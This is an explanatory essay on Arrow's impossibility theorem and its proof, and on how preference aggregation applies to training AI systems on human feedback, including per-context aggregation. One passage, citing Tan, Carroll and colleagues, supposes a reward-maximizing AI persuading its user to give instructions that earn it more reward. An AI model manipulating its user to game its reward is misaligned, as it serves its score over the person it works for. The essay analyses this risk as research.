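# Arrow's impossibility theorem and context-specific preference aggregation for AI systems

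## Rankings, voting rules and preference data

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups make joint decisions when their members want or believe different things. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, any rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into one social ranking must either break one of a few modest conditions or let one person dictate the result. According to *Social Choice Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took this to show that populist democracy is impossible, while others, most prominently the economist Amartya Sen, concluded that rankings alone carry too little information for satisfactory social decisions.

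More recently, AI researchers have taken an interest in the theorem. Companies train chatbots on many people's judgments about which replies are better, and those people disagree. Some researchers would therefore combine preferences separately within each context instead of seeking a single ranking that holds everywhere, so a system could settle disputes about medical advice differently from disputes about political jokes. Whether this avoids Arrow's result, and what it sacrifices to do so, depends on exactly what the theorem takes as input and requires as output.

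### Alternatives, profiles and rules

An alternative is an option under consideration, such as a candidate, a tax rate or a chatbot's reply. An individual ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. It is complete, so for any two alternatives the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is also transitive, so someone who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. A profile consists of one ranking from each person.

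A social welfare function is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one social ranking, which must also be complete and transitive. A social choice function picks a winner and leaves the other alternatives unordered. A social ranking gives a winner, the alternative at the top, but knowing the winner is not generally enough to order the rest.

Formally, such a rule is a table that lists an outcome for each profile. Three people who each rank three alternatives without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. If the social ranking has no ties either, there are 6 to the power 216 different rules, a number with 169 digits. Nearly all of them are useless. For example, one reverses the first person's ranking, and another ignores everyone's preferences. Arrow wrote down conditions that any decent rule should meet and then asked which rules satisfy them all.

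### The majority cycle

The obvious rule for ranking two alternatives is to put the one more people prefer first. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this rule can go wrong with three alternatives. Suppose one person ranks a above b above c, or abc for short, a second has bca, and a third has cab. They then vote on each pair of alternatives.

| Contest | Person 1 (abc) | Person 2 (bca) | Person 3 (cab) | Result |
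|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

Suppose a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. This is a majority cycle, and it can occur even though each person's ranking is consistent. Pairwise majority voting therefore does not always produce a social ranking or even a winner, since every alternative in the cycle loses to another. If a chairperson holds two votes in sequence, with the winner of the first facing the remaining alternative, the order determines the final winner. If the first vote is a against b, c wins; if it is b against c, a wins; and if it is c against a, b wins.

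It is less clear how often cycles occur. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six strict rankings of three alternatives, and about 6 percent of the divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that with three or more people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of alternatives grows. Their proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently from a common random process, and that the appeal of the alternatives stays within a fixed range however many there are. Real opinions have more structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from the assumption that every profile is equally likely make cycles much rarer. Cycles are therefore not freak events, but the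 high estimates come from models in which people's views have little in common.

### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, defended a different method. With three alternatives, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last; with m alternatives the top place earns m − 1 points and each place below it one fewer. The points add up to a total for each alternative, and the totals give the social ranking. (Some texts count from m down to 1. That adds the same amount to every total and changes nothing.)

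The Borda count ranks alternatives by their point totals, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle. In the three-person example, each alternative gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. The result is a three-way tie, which is uninformative but still a valid ranking.

Even where the majority has no cycle, though, the two methods can part ways. Suppose three people rank abc and two rank bca. A majority of three to two prefers a to b, and the same majority prefers a to c, while all five prefer b to c. Pairwise majority voting therefore gives abc. The Borda totals are:

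- a: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- b: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- c: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

Borda puts b first, even though three of the five people prefer a to every other option. The argument for b is that the other two people rank a last, while nobody ranks b lower than second. Calculation can't settle which of these considerations should matter more, which is why Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment".

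Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, construct a profile of 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners. The Borda count ranks the alternatives CBA. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, gives ABC. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, gives BCA.

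The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. This condition requires the social order of two alternatives to depend only on how people order those two.

### What a number can add to a ranking

Everything so far uses ordinal information, which is only the order of the options. A person who ranks abc may love a and barely tolerate b, or may find the two almost equal, and the ranking is the same either way. The Borda count has the same limitation. It counts each step down a ranking as a one-point difference for every person, because rankings don't record how strongly anyone prefers one option to the next.

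Cardinal information also records the size of the gaps between outcomes. If someone's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them, is 10 for a, 9 for b and 0 for c, then b is nearly as good as a, and c is much worse. As with a temperature scale, the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, but it is a fact that the gap between b and c is nine times the gap between a and b.

Adding up people's utilities to make a collective choice assumes that a unit of utility measures the same amount of good for each person. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for x and 0 for y, and Ben's are 4 for x and 6 for y. The sums are 14 for x and 6 for y, so x wins. If Ben's utilities are rewritten in a unit one tenth the size, they become 40 and 60. Nothing about Ben has changed, but the sums are now 50 for x and 60 for y, so y wins. This is the problem of comparing utilities between persons, and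 different rules need different comparisons. Maximizing the sum requires comparing gains and losses (does Ana gain more from x than Ben loses?), while helping whoever is worst off requires comparing levels (is Ana better off than Ben?).

Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so his theorem uses only rankings. Sen later proved that the impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities if they cannot be compared between people. Acceptable rules exist once either levels or gains of utility are comparable. Comparability is therefore one of the main ways to avoid the impossibility, and it does not involve contexts.

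It is unclear whether anyone can compare different people's well-being fairly. A common proposal puts everyone's best outcome at one level and everyone's worst at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. On the proposed scale, the two are equally well off when each gets what they like, but it is far from obvious that a fair planner should agree. This question rarely comes up in voting, because ballots usually collect at most a ranking.

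### How a language model learns from comparisons

AI developers collect mostly ordinal information too, and for a practical reason. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that a person cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say that one response is better than another. The standard way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps:

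1. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions.
2. Annotators compare several replies to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a single score.
3. The developers let the language model write new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

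*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected rankings to train InstructGPT, an early model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time, for some 33,000 prompts in total. Each pair of replies in a ranking counts as one comparison, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model is used to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one reply to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, while a reply with a one-point lead wins about 73 percent of comparisons and one with a two-point lead wins about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the annotators' recorded choices as well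 as possible. Adding ten points to every score would leave the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The scores measure how often a reply wins rather than how much good it does anyone, even though they look like cardinal utilities.

In the third step, developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Without it, training tends to produce replies that score highly only because of errors in the reward model.

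Lambert treats RLHF as now just one part of a larger set of methods, which includes training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. AI models also supply some of the comparisons, and outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. If the judge works from written principles, somebody still has to decide who has a say in writing them, as Conitzer and colleagues point out.

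### Aggregation without a chosen rule

None of these steps involves a vote or requires a developer to choose between Borda and majority rule. InstructGPT's annotators nevertheless disagreed, and any two of them gave the same verdict only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so much of the disagreement never appeared as conflicting labels on the same pair. It remained in the pooled data, which was used to produce a single score for each reply.

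A reward model's scores rank the replies to a prompt. The ranking is complete, because any two replies either tie or one scores higher, and transitive, because if a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c. A social welfare function must also produce a complete and transitive ranking. By training a reward model on annotators' judgments, developers aggregate those judgments, whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so. Rawat describes the result as a hidden social welfare function that can behave much like the Borda count.

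A reward model cannot represent a majority cycle, because it gives each reply a single score. Suppose three annotators rank three replies to one prompt as abc, bca and cab. To agree with every majority, a reward model would have to score a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, leaving exact ties aside, some reward model matches the majority's preferences if and only if there is no majority cycle. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these three rankings gives three equal scores, by symmetry. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one.

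Pooling comparisons also hides the source of ordinary disagreement. If a beats b in 70 percent of comparisons, the fitted gap is about 0.85 points, whether seven people in ten firmly prefer a and the other three firmly prefer b, or all ten are unsure and each picks a seven times out of ten. RLHF methods assume something like the second case, where there is one true reward function and people report it with some noise. If that is right, averaging removes error. In the first case, the split comes from a conflict between people rather than from error, and pooling their answers settles the conflict by a rule that nobody has defended.

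Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. Dividing people into groups is one way to avoid a single collective judgment, and dividing up situations is another. Preference data are already partly divided by situation, because annotators compare replies to the same prompt and never have to say whether a good answer about tax law is better than a good bedtime story. Arrow, by contrast, asked for one ranking of all the options, which leaves the question of whether his theorem still applies if nobody seeks a ranking across all situations.

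## Arrow's theorem, its conditions and its proof

Arrow's theorem is about a finite group of people and a fixed set of at least three alternatives. It involves five conditions on a rule for combining the people's rankings:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
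- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, then the social order of x and y is also the same in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer.

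No rule meets all five conditions. Equivalently, any rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, list only two exceptions: dictatorships and rules for fewer than three alternatives.

The definition of a social welfare function already includes social ordering, but listing this condition separately makes it easier to see which rules fail it.

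### Origin

Arrow developed the theorem as a graduate student while doing research at the RAND Corporation, then a US Air Force project, and the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. He first published it in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, which proves the case of two people and three alternatives and states that the result holds for any number of people. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951, and he restated the conditions in its second edition in 1963.

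The 1950 list had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. Under positive association, if society ranks x above y, it still does so after x rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes. Under citizens' sovereignty, no pair of alternatives has a social ranking that is fixed regardless of people's preferences. Together with IIA, these two conditions imply weak Pareto. By citizens' sovereignty, society ranks x above y in some profile. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, x stays above y by positive association. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by IIA society ranks x above y in every profile where everyone prefers x to y. The modern version, which assumes weak Pareto in place of the two conditions, therefore covers every rule that the 1950 version covered.

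### The five conditions and the rules that break them

Unrestricted domain suits a group that must agree on a rule before anyone knows what the others will prefer. With three people and three alternatives, allowing ties raises the number of profiles from 216 to 2,197, because each person then has 13 possible rankings instead of six. Pairwise majority voting breaks the condition if it returns no result when the majorities fail to form a ranking, but it still meets the other four conditions.

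Unrestricted domain is too strong a condition where some preferences cannot arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of dividing a pie among selfish people, where the rule needn't allow for anyone preferring a smaller slice. However, excluding a few odd profiles does not generally remove the impossibility, since versions of the theorem hold under weaker domain conditions. Unrestricted domain concerns the different ways of ranking one given set of alternatives. It does not require the rule to work for every set, so a rule can satisfy it when there are only two alternatives.

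Pairwise majority voting violates the social ordering condition because it can produce majority cycles. Arrow thought that then-recent votes in the US Congress on federal aid to education showed the problem in a pure form. The three alternatives were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Arrow first argued for the condition by describing a community that repeatedly faces the same alternatives, such as disarmament, cold war and hot war, though not always all of them at once. He thought a rational community would rank the alternatives once and then choose the highest-ranked one available each time. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies a standard for individual choice to a group. In 1963 Arrow gave a different reason, which is that a transitive ranking makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. This answers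 Buchanan better, because a chairperson who can pick the winner of a majority cycle by choosing the order of the votes is a problem whether or not standards for individual choice apply to groups.

Unanimity rules can also fail to produce a social ordering. One version ranks x above y only if everyone prefers x, and leaves all other pairs unranked, so its ranking is often incomplete. Another version declares a tie whenever people disagree. Suppose Ana ranks abc and Ben ranks cab. Both prefer a to b, but they disagree about the other two pairs, so the rule puts a above b and ties c with both. Transitivity then requires a to be above c, but the rule ties them, so the result is not a ranking.

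Under this second version, strict social preferences are transitive, but ties may not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, completeness, weak Pareto and IIA, and requires transitivity only for strict preferences, it must be an oligarchy. This means that some group of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto a strict social preference that goes against their own. In the example with Ana and Ben, the group is the whole population, so everyone has this veto.

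Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up. Arrow wrote that it could be disputed only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". A fixed ranking taken from a religious code violates it, since the ranking stays the same even if everyone disagrees with it. Plurality voting, which ranks alternatives by how many people put them first, also violates it. If everyone ranks a first, b second and c third, then b and c tie with zero first places, although everyone prefers b to c.

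Unanimity nevertheless counts for little in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, but only because each overestimates his chance of winning. Separately, Sen found that with an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto conflicts with giving even two people the final say over one private matter each, such as which side to sleep on.

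Non-dictatorship excludes any rule that copies one person's ranking. Such a rule meets all the other conditions: it works for any profile, its output is a ranking because it is the dictator's own, it places x above y whenever everyone does, and its order of x and y depends only on how the dictator orders them. The theorem doesn't depend on a demanding idea of democracy, because non-dictatorship requires much less than political equality. One person can have ten times as many votes as anyone else without being a dictator, provided the others can sometimes outvote them.

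### The dispute over IIA

Almost all familiar methods for ranking three or more alternatives break IIA. In the earlier example, three people ranked abc and two ranked bca, and the Borda count put b first with 7 points to a's 6. If the two people swap c and a, so that they rank bac, a gets 8 points and b still has 7. a then overtakes b, even though nobody has changed their view of a against b.

The example also shows why someone might want IIA. If the two people's honest ranking is bac, they can make b win by pretending to prefer c to a. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy IIA because those that don't suffer from "gross manipulability". Borda is said to have replied to complaints about manipulation that he meant his method for honest people.

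Arrow defended IIA with an example that did not involve strategic voting. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their rankings. He thought officials should clearly cross out the dead candidate's name and apply the procedure to the remaining names. Critics have pointed out that this example doesn't quite fit IIA, because the voters' preferences stay the same while the available candidates change. IIA compares two different sets of preferences over the same candidates.

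Another of his examples comes closer to the real disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division of bread and wine, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is lost. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration", but he accepted that this was a value judgment.

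The political theorist Gerry Mackie has questioned whether the excluded alternatives are irrelevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, IIA means that the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush cannot depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot and his supporters' views were as easy to observe as anyone's.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects to IIA on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they rank this division against the one with their baskets swapped. A planner who wants to favour divisions without envy must therefore use those rankings even when comparing the current division with a third one, and IIA forbids this. Fleurbaey's objection is stronger than Mackie's because the excluded information bears directly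 on how good the two options are.

Under IIA, a rule can still settle a against b by simple majority and c against d by a two-thirds vote. It can also consider facts other than preferences, such as whether a transfer of money goes from rich to poor or from poor to rich. IIA requires only that the ranking of each pair stay the same whenever each person's preference over that pair stays the same. So the theorem covers rules that treat different subjects differently, as long as they produce one ranking of everything.

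### Why the conditions conflict

A strict ranking of three alternatives, a, b and c, can be written as yes-or-no answers to three questions: is a better than b, is b better than c, and is c better than a? Of the eight possible patterns of answers, six correspond to rankings, and the other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) describe a recent proof by the economist Massimo D'Antoni that represents preferences this way, and they extend it to rankings with ties.

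With three alternatives, people's preferences can be written as a table with one column for each person and one row for each pairwise question, such as "is a better than b?" Each column is consistent because it comes from one person's ranking. Under IIA, the rule must answer each question using only that row, which isn't enough to tell whether the collective answers will fit together. A dictatorship avoids this problem because it copies one person's column.

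### From one pair to every pair

The best-known proof uses groups that can force a result. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) presents it as two lemmas, in a form that goes back to Sen. The proof shows that any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the other people prefer. A group is called decisive if this holds for every ordered pair of alternatives. If a decisive group has only one member, that person is a dictator.

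The proof also needs a weaker property. A group prevails for x over y if x comes out above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone outside it prefers y to x. Because of IIA, if x comes out above y in one profile where people divide this way, it does so in every such profile.

We claim that a group that prevails for a single pair is decisive for all pairs. Let G be a group that prevails for a over b, and let c be any third alternative. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle the following profile.

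| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Everyone in G | a, then b, then c |
| Everyone else | b first; a and c below it, in either order or tied |

The social ranking puts a above b, because G prevails for that pair and everyone outside G prefers b to a. It puts b above c by weak Pareto, and therefore a above c by transitivity. The people outside G could have ordered a and c in any way, and by IIA the social order of a and c depends only on individual preferences between those two. So the social ranking puts a above c whenever everyone in G prefers a to c, which means G is decisive for a over c.

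The same reasoning works with c at the other end.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Everyone in G | c, then a, then b |
| Everyone else | a last; b and c above it, in either order or tied |

In the social ranking, c is above a by weak Pareto, and a is above b because G prevails. Hence c is above b no matter how the people outside G rank b and c, so G is decisive for c over b.

These profiles allow two moves. Starting from a pair for which G prevails, one can replace either the lower alternative or the upper alternative with a third one, and G is decisive for the new pair. A group that is decisive for a pair also prevails for it, so the moves can continue:

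a over b → a over c → b over c → b over a → c over a → c over b → a over b

These moves cover all six ordered pairs of three alternatives. The last one shows that G, which at first only prevailed for a over b, is fully decisive for that pair. If there are more alternatives, the same moves bring them in one at a time. Arrow's 1950 proof for two people goes through the same six pairs in the same order.

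### From everyone to one person

Next, we show that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. We divide the members into two parts, the Reds and the Blues, with at least one person in each. The following profile has the same three rankings as Condorcet's cycle.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Reds | a, then b, then c |
| Blues | c, then a, then b |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone | b, then c, then a |

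The Reds and Blues all prefer a to b, and together they are decisive, so the social ranking places a above b. By completeness, it must also place c relative to a, which gives two cases.

Suppose the social ranking puts a above c. Only the Reds prefer a to c, while the Blues and everyone else prefer c to a. The Reds have therefore prevailed on a over c against everyone else, so by the previous argument they are decisive for all pairs.

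Suppose instead that c is above or level with a. Since a is above b, transitivity puts c above b. The Blues prefer c to b, and everyone else, including the Reds, prefers b to c. The Blues have therefore prevailed for c over b, so they are decisive for all pairs.

In either case, one of the two parts is decisive, and it is smaller than the original group. The rule determines which part.

By weak Pareto, the group of all people is decisive. We can split it into two nonempty parts, keep one that is decisive, and repeat the process with that part. The group gets smaller each time, and the number of people is finite, so we eventually reach a decisive group of one. That person is a dictator, which contradicts non-dictatorship and completes the proof.

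Under majority rule with three people, any two form a majority and are therefore decisive. If one of the two is the Reds and the other the Blues, majorities rank a above b and c above a. Transitivity would then require c above b, but two of the three people prefer b to c, so the argument fails at the step that uses social ordering. With the Borda count, the argument fails because IIA does not hold: the social ranking of two alternatives can change when people rearrange the others.

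*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) contains a related proof for rankings without ties, which shows that the decisive groups must have three properties. The group of all people is decisive. A group is decisive if and only if the people outside it are not. If two groups are decisive, so is the group of people who belong to both. Majorities in a society of three lack this last property. Persons 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do persons 2 and 3, but only person 2 is in both, and person 2 can't outvote the others. In a finite society, repeatedly taking the overlap of decisive groups leads to a single person. The theorem specifies a finite society because the groups could go on shrinking forever in an infinite one.

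There are many other proofs. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) mentions pivotal voters as well as decisive groups. In a pivotal-voter proof, people change their preferences one after another until one person's change reverses the social ranking. The proof then shows that this person is a dictator.

### Two alternatives and May's theorem

Both parts of the proof need a third alternative. The first part uses c to extend G's influence from one pair to another. In the second, the Reds and Blues rank c differently while agreeing on a and b. With only two alternatives, there are no others for IIA to exclude, and cycles are impossible. Majority rule then satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions.

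The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is also the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies four conditions of his own:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of votes.
- Anonymity: exchanging votes between people makes no difference to the result.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people switch to x when x was winning or tied, and nobody switches away, x wins.

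Anonymity is much stronger than non-dictatorship, since it rules out any difference in voting power, such as giving some people more votes than others. A jury system that convicts only on a two-thirds vote and otherwise acquits violates neutrality, perhaps for good reason. Requiring two-thirds for either alternative and declaring a tie otherwise violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often fails to break the tie.

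May's result is easy to prove when everyone votes for one alternative or the other. Suppose the votes divide equally. If everyone reverses their vote, each side still has the same number of votes, so by anonymity the result stays the same. By neutrality the result must also reverse, so it must be a tie. Any majority for x can arise from an equal division when some people switch to x, and positive responsiveness then makes x the winner.

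If the number of voters is odd, the proof cannot start from an equal division. Suppose, for contradiction, that x does not win when it leads y by one vote. By anonymity and neutrality, y does not win when it leads x by one vote either. If one person switches from y to x when y leads by one vote, x then leads by one vote and, by positive responsiveness, wins. This contradicts the supposition. Further switches extend the result to larger majorities.

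So exactly one rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions when there are two alternatives, but with three or more, only dictatorships satisfy a list that requires less equality.

### Common misreadings

No voting method can satisfy all five conditions at once, and in practice most methods violate IIA. This does not mean that voting is impossible, though some people read the theorem that way. Elections produce winners all the time, and a committee using the Borda count will always get a ranking. Arrow's own wording may have encouraged the misunderstanding. He wrote that, without prior assumptions about people's preferences, no method of voting, "no matter how complicated", would remove the paradox of voting, but he meant methods that satisfy his other conditions.

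Not every profile leads to a cycle. When everyone has the same ranking, for instance, majority rule returns that ranking. As Livson and Prokopenko formulate the theorem, a rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship must produce an intransitive result for at least one profile. They also prove the stronger result that, for some profile, the cycle runs through all the alternatives. A cycle among three alternatives could still leave a fourth clearly on top, whereas a cycle through all of them leaves no first, second or last place. Neither result shows how often such profiles occur.

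The theorem also does not imply that there must be an actual dictator. Only a rule that satisfies the other four conditions must have one, and hardly any real institution uses such a rule.

A dictator in Arrow's sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. He and his neighbour always agree, so they form a majority, and the committee prefers whatever Zelig prefers. He is therefore a dictator by definition, although he only copies his neighbour's opinions. The example works because profiles in which the two disagree never arise. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator also gets their way when everyone else wants the opposite, which is much closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

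## What aggregation within a context means and why it is proposed

Arrow's theorem is about combining the preferences of a fixed group of people over a fixed set of alternatives. Researchers who want to aggregate preferences separately in each context would split this problem into many smaller ones. They would split it in different ways because they use "context" to mean at least four different things.

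### Four senses of context

The first is the situation, meaning the circumstances in which someone acts or the request an AI system has received. For a chatbot, this is the prompt, which can include the whole conversation so far. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) compares a comedy-writing assistant with a technical-support assistant. Swear words can suit the comedy assistant but not the technical-support one, even if the same model runs both.

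The second sense of context is the menu, the set of alternatives available in a given choice. In the earlier Borda example, three people rank abc and two rank bca. Here a could be one answer to a user's question, and b and c two wordings of a different answer. With all three on the menu, b beats a by 7 points to 6. Without c, a beats b by 3 to 2. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such near-duplicates are common in AI training because developers sample candidate replies from a language model, which tends to produce a few substantive answers in many phrasings. The number of phrasings can then affect the scores that a reward model learns.

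Context can also mean the group of people served. A school might want a chatbot that follows the preferences of its teachers and parents, while a games company would consult its players. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "standing" for the right to have one's views counted, and shows that the users of a system are not always the right group. Passengers in a self-driving car may want to go faster, which means more pollution for everyone else. If the car learns only from its passengers, the other people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. Baum cites a finding that the way such cars are programmed changes their energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent.

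Finally, a context can be one issue within a larger decision. Suppose a company must decide in one policy whether its chatbot swears, takes sides in politics and gives medical advice. With two options on each issue, there are eight possible policies. Deciding issue by issue replaces a ranking of all eight with three separate votes. Issues differ from situations because all the decisions apply to the same product at once, and someone's view on one may depend on the others. A parent might accept swearing only if the chatbot also stays out of politics.

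Proposals often mix these senses. For example, a role such as tutor or driver covers many situations and usually affects its own group of people.

### A formal statement

Let C be the set of contexts. Each context c in C has three components:

- a set of options X_c
- a group of people N_c whose preferences count
- a rule F_c that turns every admissible profile of those people's rankings of X_c into a social ranking of X_c

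Local aggregation applies each context's rule separately. It produces one social ranking per context and no comparison between options in different contexts. The rules can differ, with majority voting in one context and the Borda count in another. If a context requires only a winner, its rule F_c can be a social choice function.

Universal aggregation uses one social welfare function whose alternatives are all pairs (c, x), where x is an option in context c. Each person ranks all the pairs, and the function combines these rankings into a single complete and transitive ranking across all contexts.

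The difference is large even in small cases. Suppose there are two contexts with three options each, and no ties. Local aggregation has 6 × 6 = 36 possible outputs, while universal aggregation has 720, the number of ways to order all six options. A universal ranking determines both local rankings, but each pair of local rankings is compatible with 20 universal rankings, because there are 20 ways to merge two ordered lists of three.

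Local rankings can contradict one another only when contexts share options. Leibo and colleagues describe a person choosing a holiday who has three sides to their personality. The health-conscious side prefers a beach to the mountains, the adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and the intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. If each side decides its own pair, every two-option menu has a valid ranking, but the three rankings together form a cycle.

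| Sense of context | What differs between contexts | Can contexts share options? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The circumstances or prompt | No, if each reply counts together with its prompt |
| Menu | The available alternatives | Yes, so the rankings can conflict |
| Group served | The people whose preferences count | Yes, and different groups may rank them differently |
| Issue | The part of the decision | No, but the outcome combines one option from each |

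Reinforcement learning from human feedback falls between local and universal aggregation. A reward model gives a number to every pair of prompt and reply, so it formally ranks all such pairs. However, annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to just one prompt would fit their choices equally well. Any comparison the scores imply between replies to different prompts is a by-product of using one network for all prompts.

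This does no harm if the system only answers the prompts it receives, but it matters if the system can influence which tasks it gets, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose a system tries to maximize its total reward over time, and that reward depends on its current instructions. If it can earn at most 10 points a day under one instruction and 6 under another, it gains 4 points a day by persuading its user to give the first. The reward function takes account of context, but adding up its values over time creates a universal ranking.

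To avoid this, Tan and colleagues suggest that a system should compare two courses of action only if they involve the same contexts at the same times. It would completely rank courses of action that share the same contexts and times, and have no preference between those that don't. It would then have no reliable tendency to steer its user towards easier instructions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this property into systems at scale.

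### What the impossibility theorems contribute

Papers in this literature often cite Arrow's theorem, but they usually justify moving from one ranking to many on other grounds. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats annotators as voters and stretches of conversation as alternatives. Mishra uses the theorem to argue that companies should disclose their voting rules or all agree on one. No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, so two companies whose annotators have identical preferences could pick different rules and end up with different models.

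The recommendation to aggregate preferences within a context comes from Sen's theorem about private matters. Mishra gives the example of someone using a chatbot in a classroom who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist, a preference other users should have no vote on. Since a democratically trained model can't respect every preference of this kind, Mishra recommends a family of models, each aligned narrowly to a task or a group of users.

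Sen's theorem shows that any rule will fail for some profile of preferences. This is weaker than Mishra's conclusion that every model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some way. Sen's conflict can arise between two people, so even a small group can face it. Narrower groups help if their members agree on the matters in question. Another way to avoid the conflict is to remove private matters from the collective decision and let each user choose their own settings.

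*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) relies more directly on Arrow's theorem, citing it as a reason to doubt that there is any universal social welfare function for AI to follow. It argues that societies have managed without one partly because social, economic and political decisions were only loosely connected and affected one another slowly. On this account, people have long decided many things locally. The paper also predicts that advanced AI will speed up decisions and connect these domains more tightly. If so, AI may weaken the separation that local aggregation depends on.

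Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, offer an impossibility argument of their own. Several cultural groups judge the same acts in the same situations, and each group marks each act as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy achieves "universal moral alignment" if it never does anything that some group finds unacceptable. Habib and colleagues assume that:

- each group's judgments are consistent
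- in some situation, one group accepts an act that another group rejects
- the system can't avoid the problem by refusing to respond, and everything it does must be acceptable to at least one group

They conclude that no single policy can satisfy every group. This doesn't follow from the assumptions as stated. Suppose one group accepts jokes about religion and another does not, but both accept jokes about the weather. A system that tells only weather jokes satisfies both groups, even though they disagree. The argument works only if there are situations in which no substantive response is acceptable to everyone. A request for help arranging an abortion may be one, since some groups would object to helping and others to refusing.

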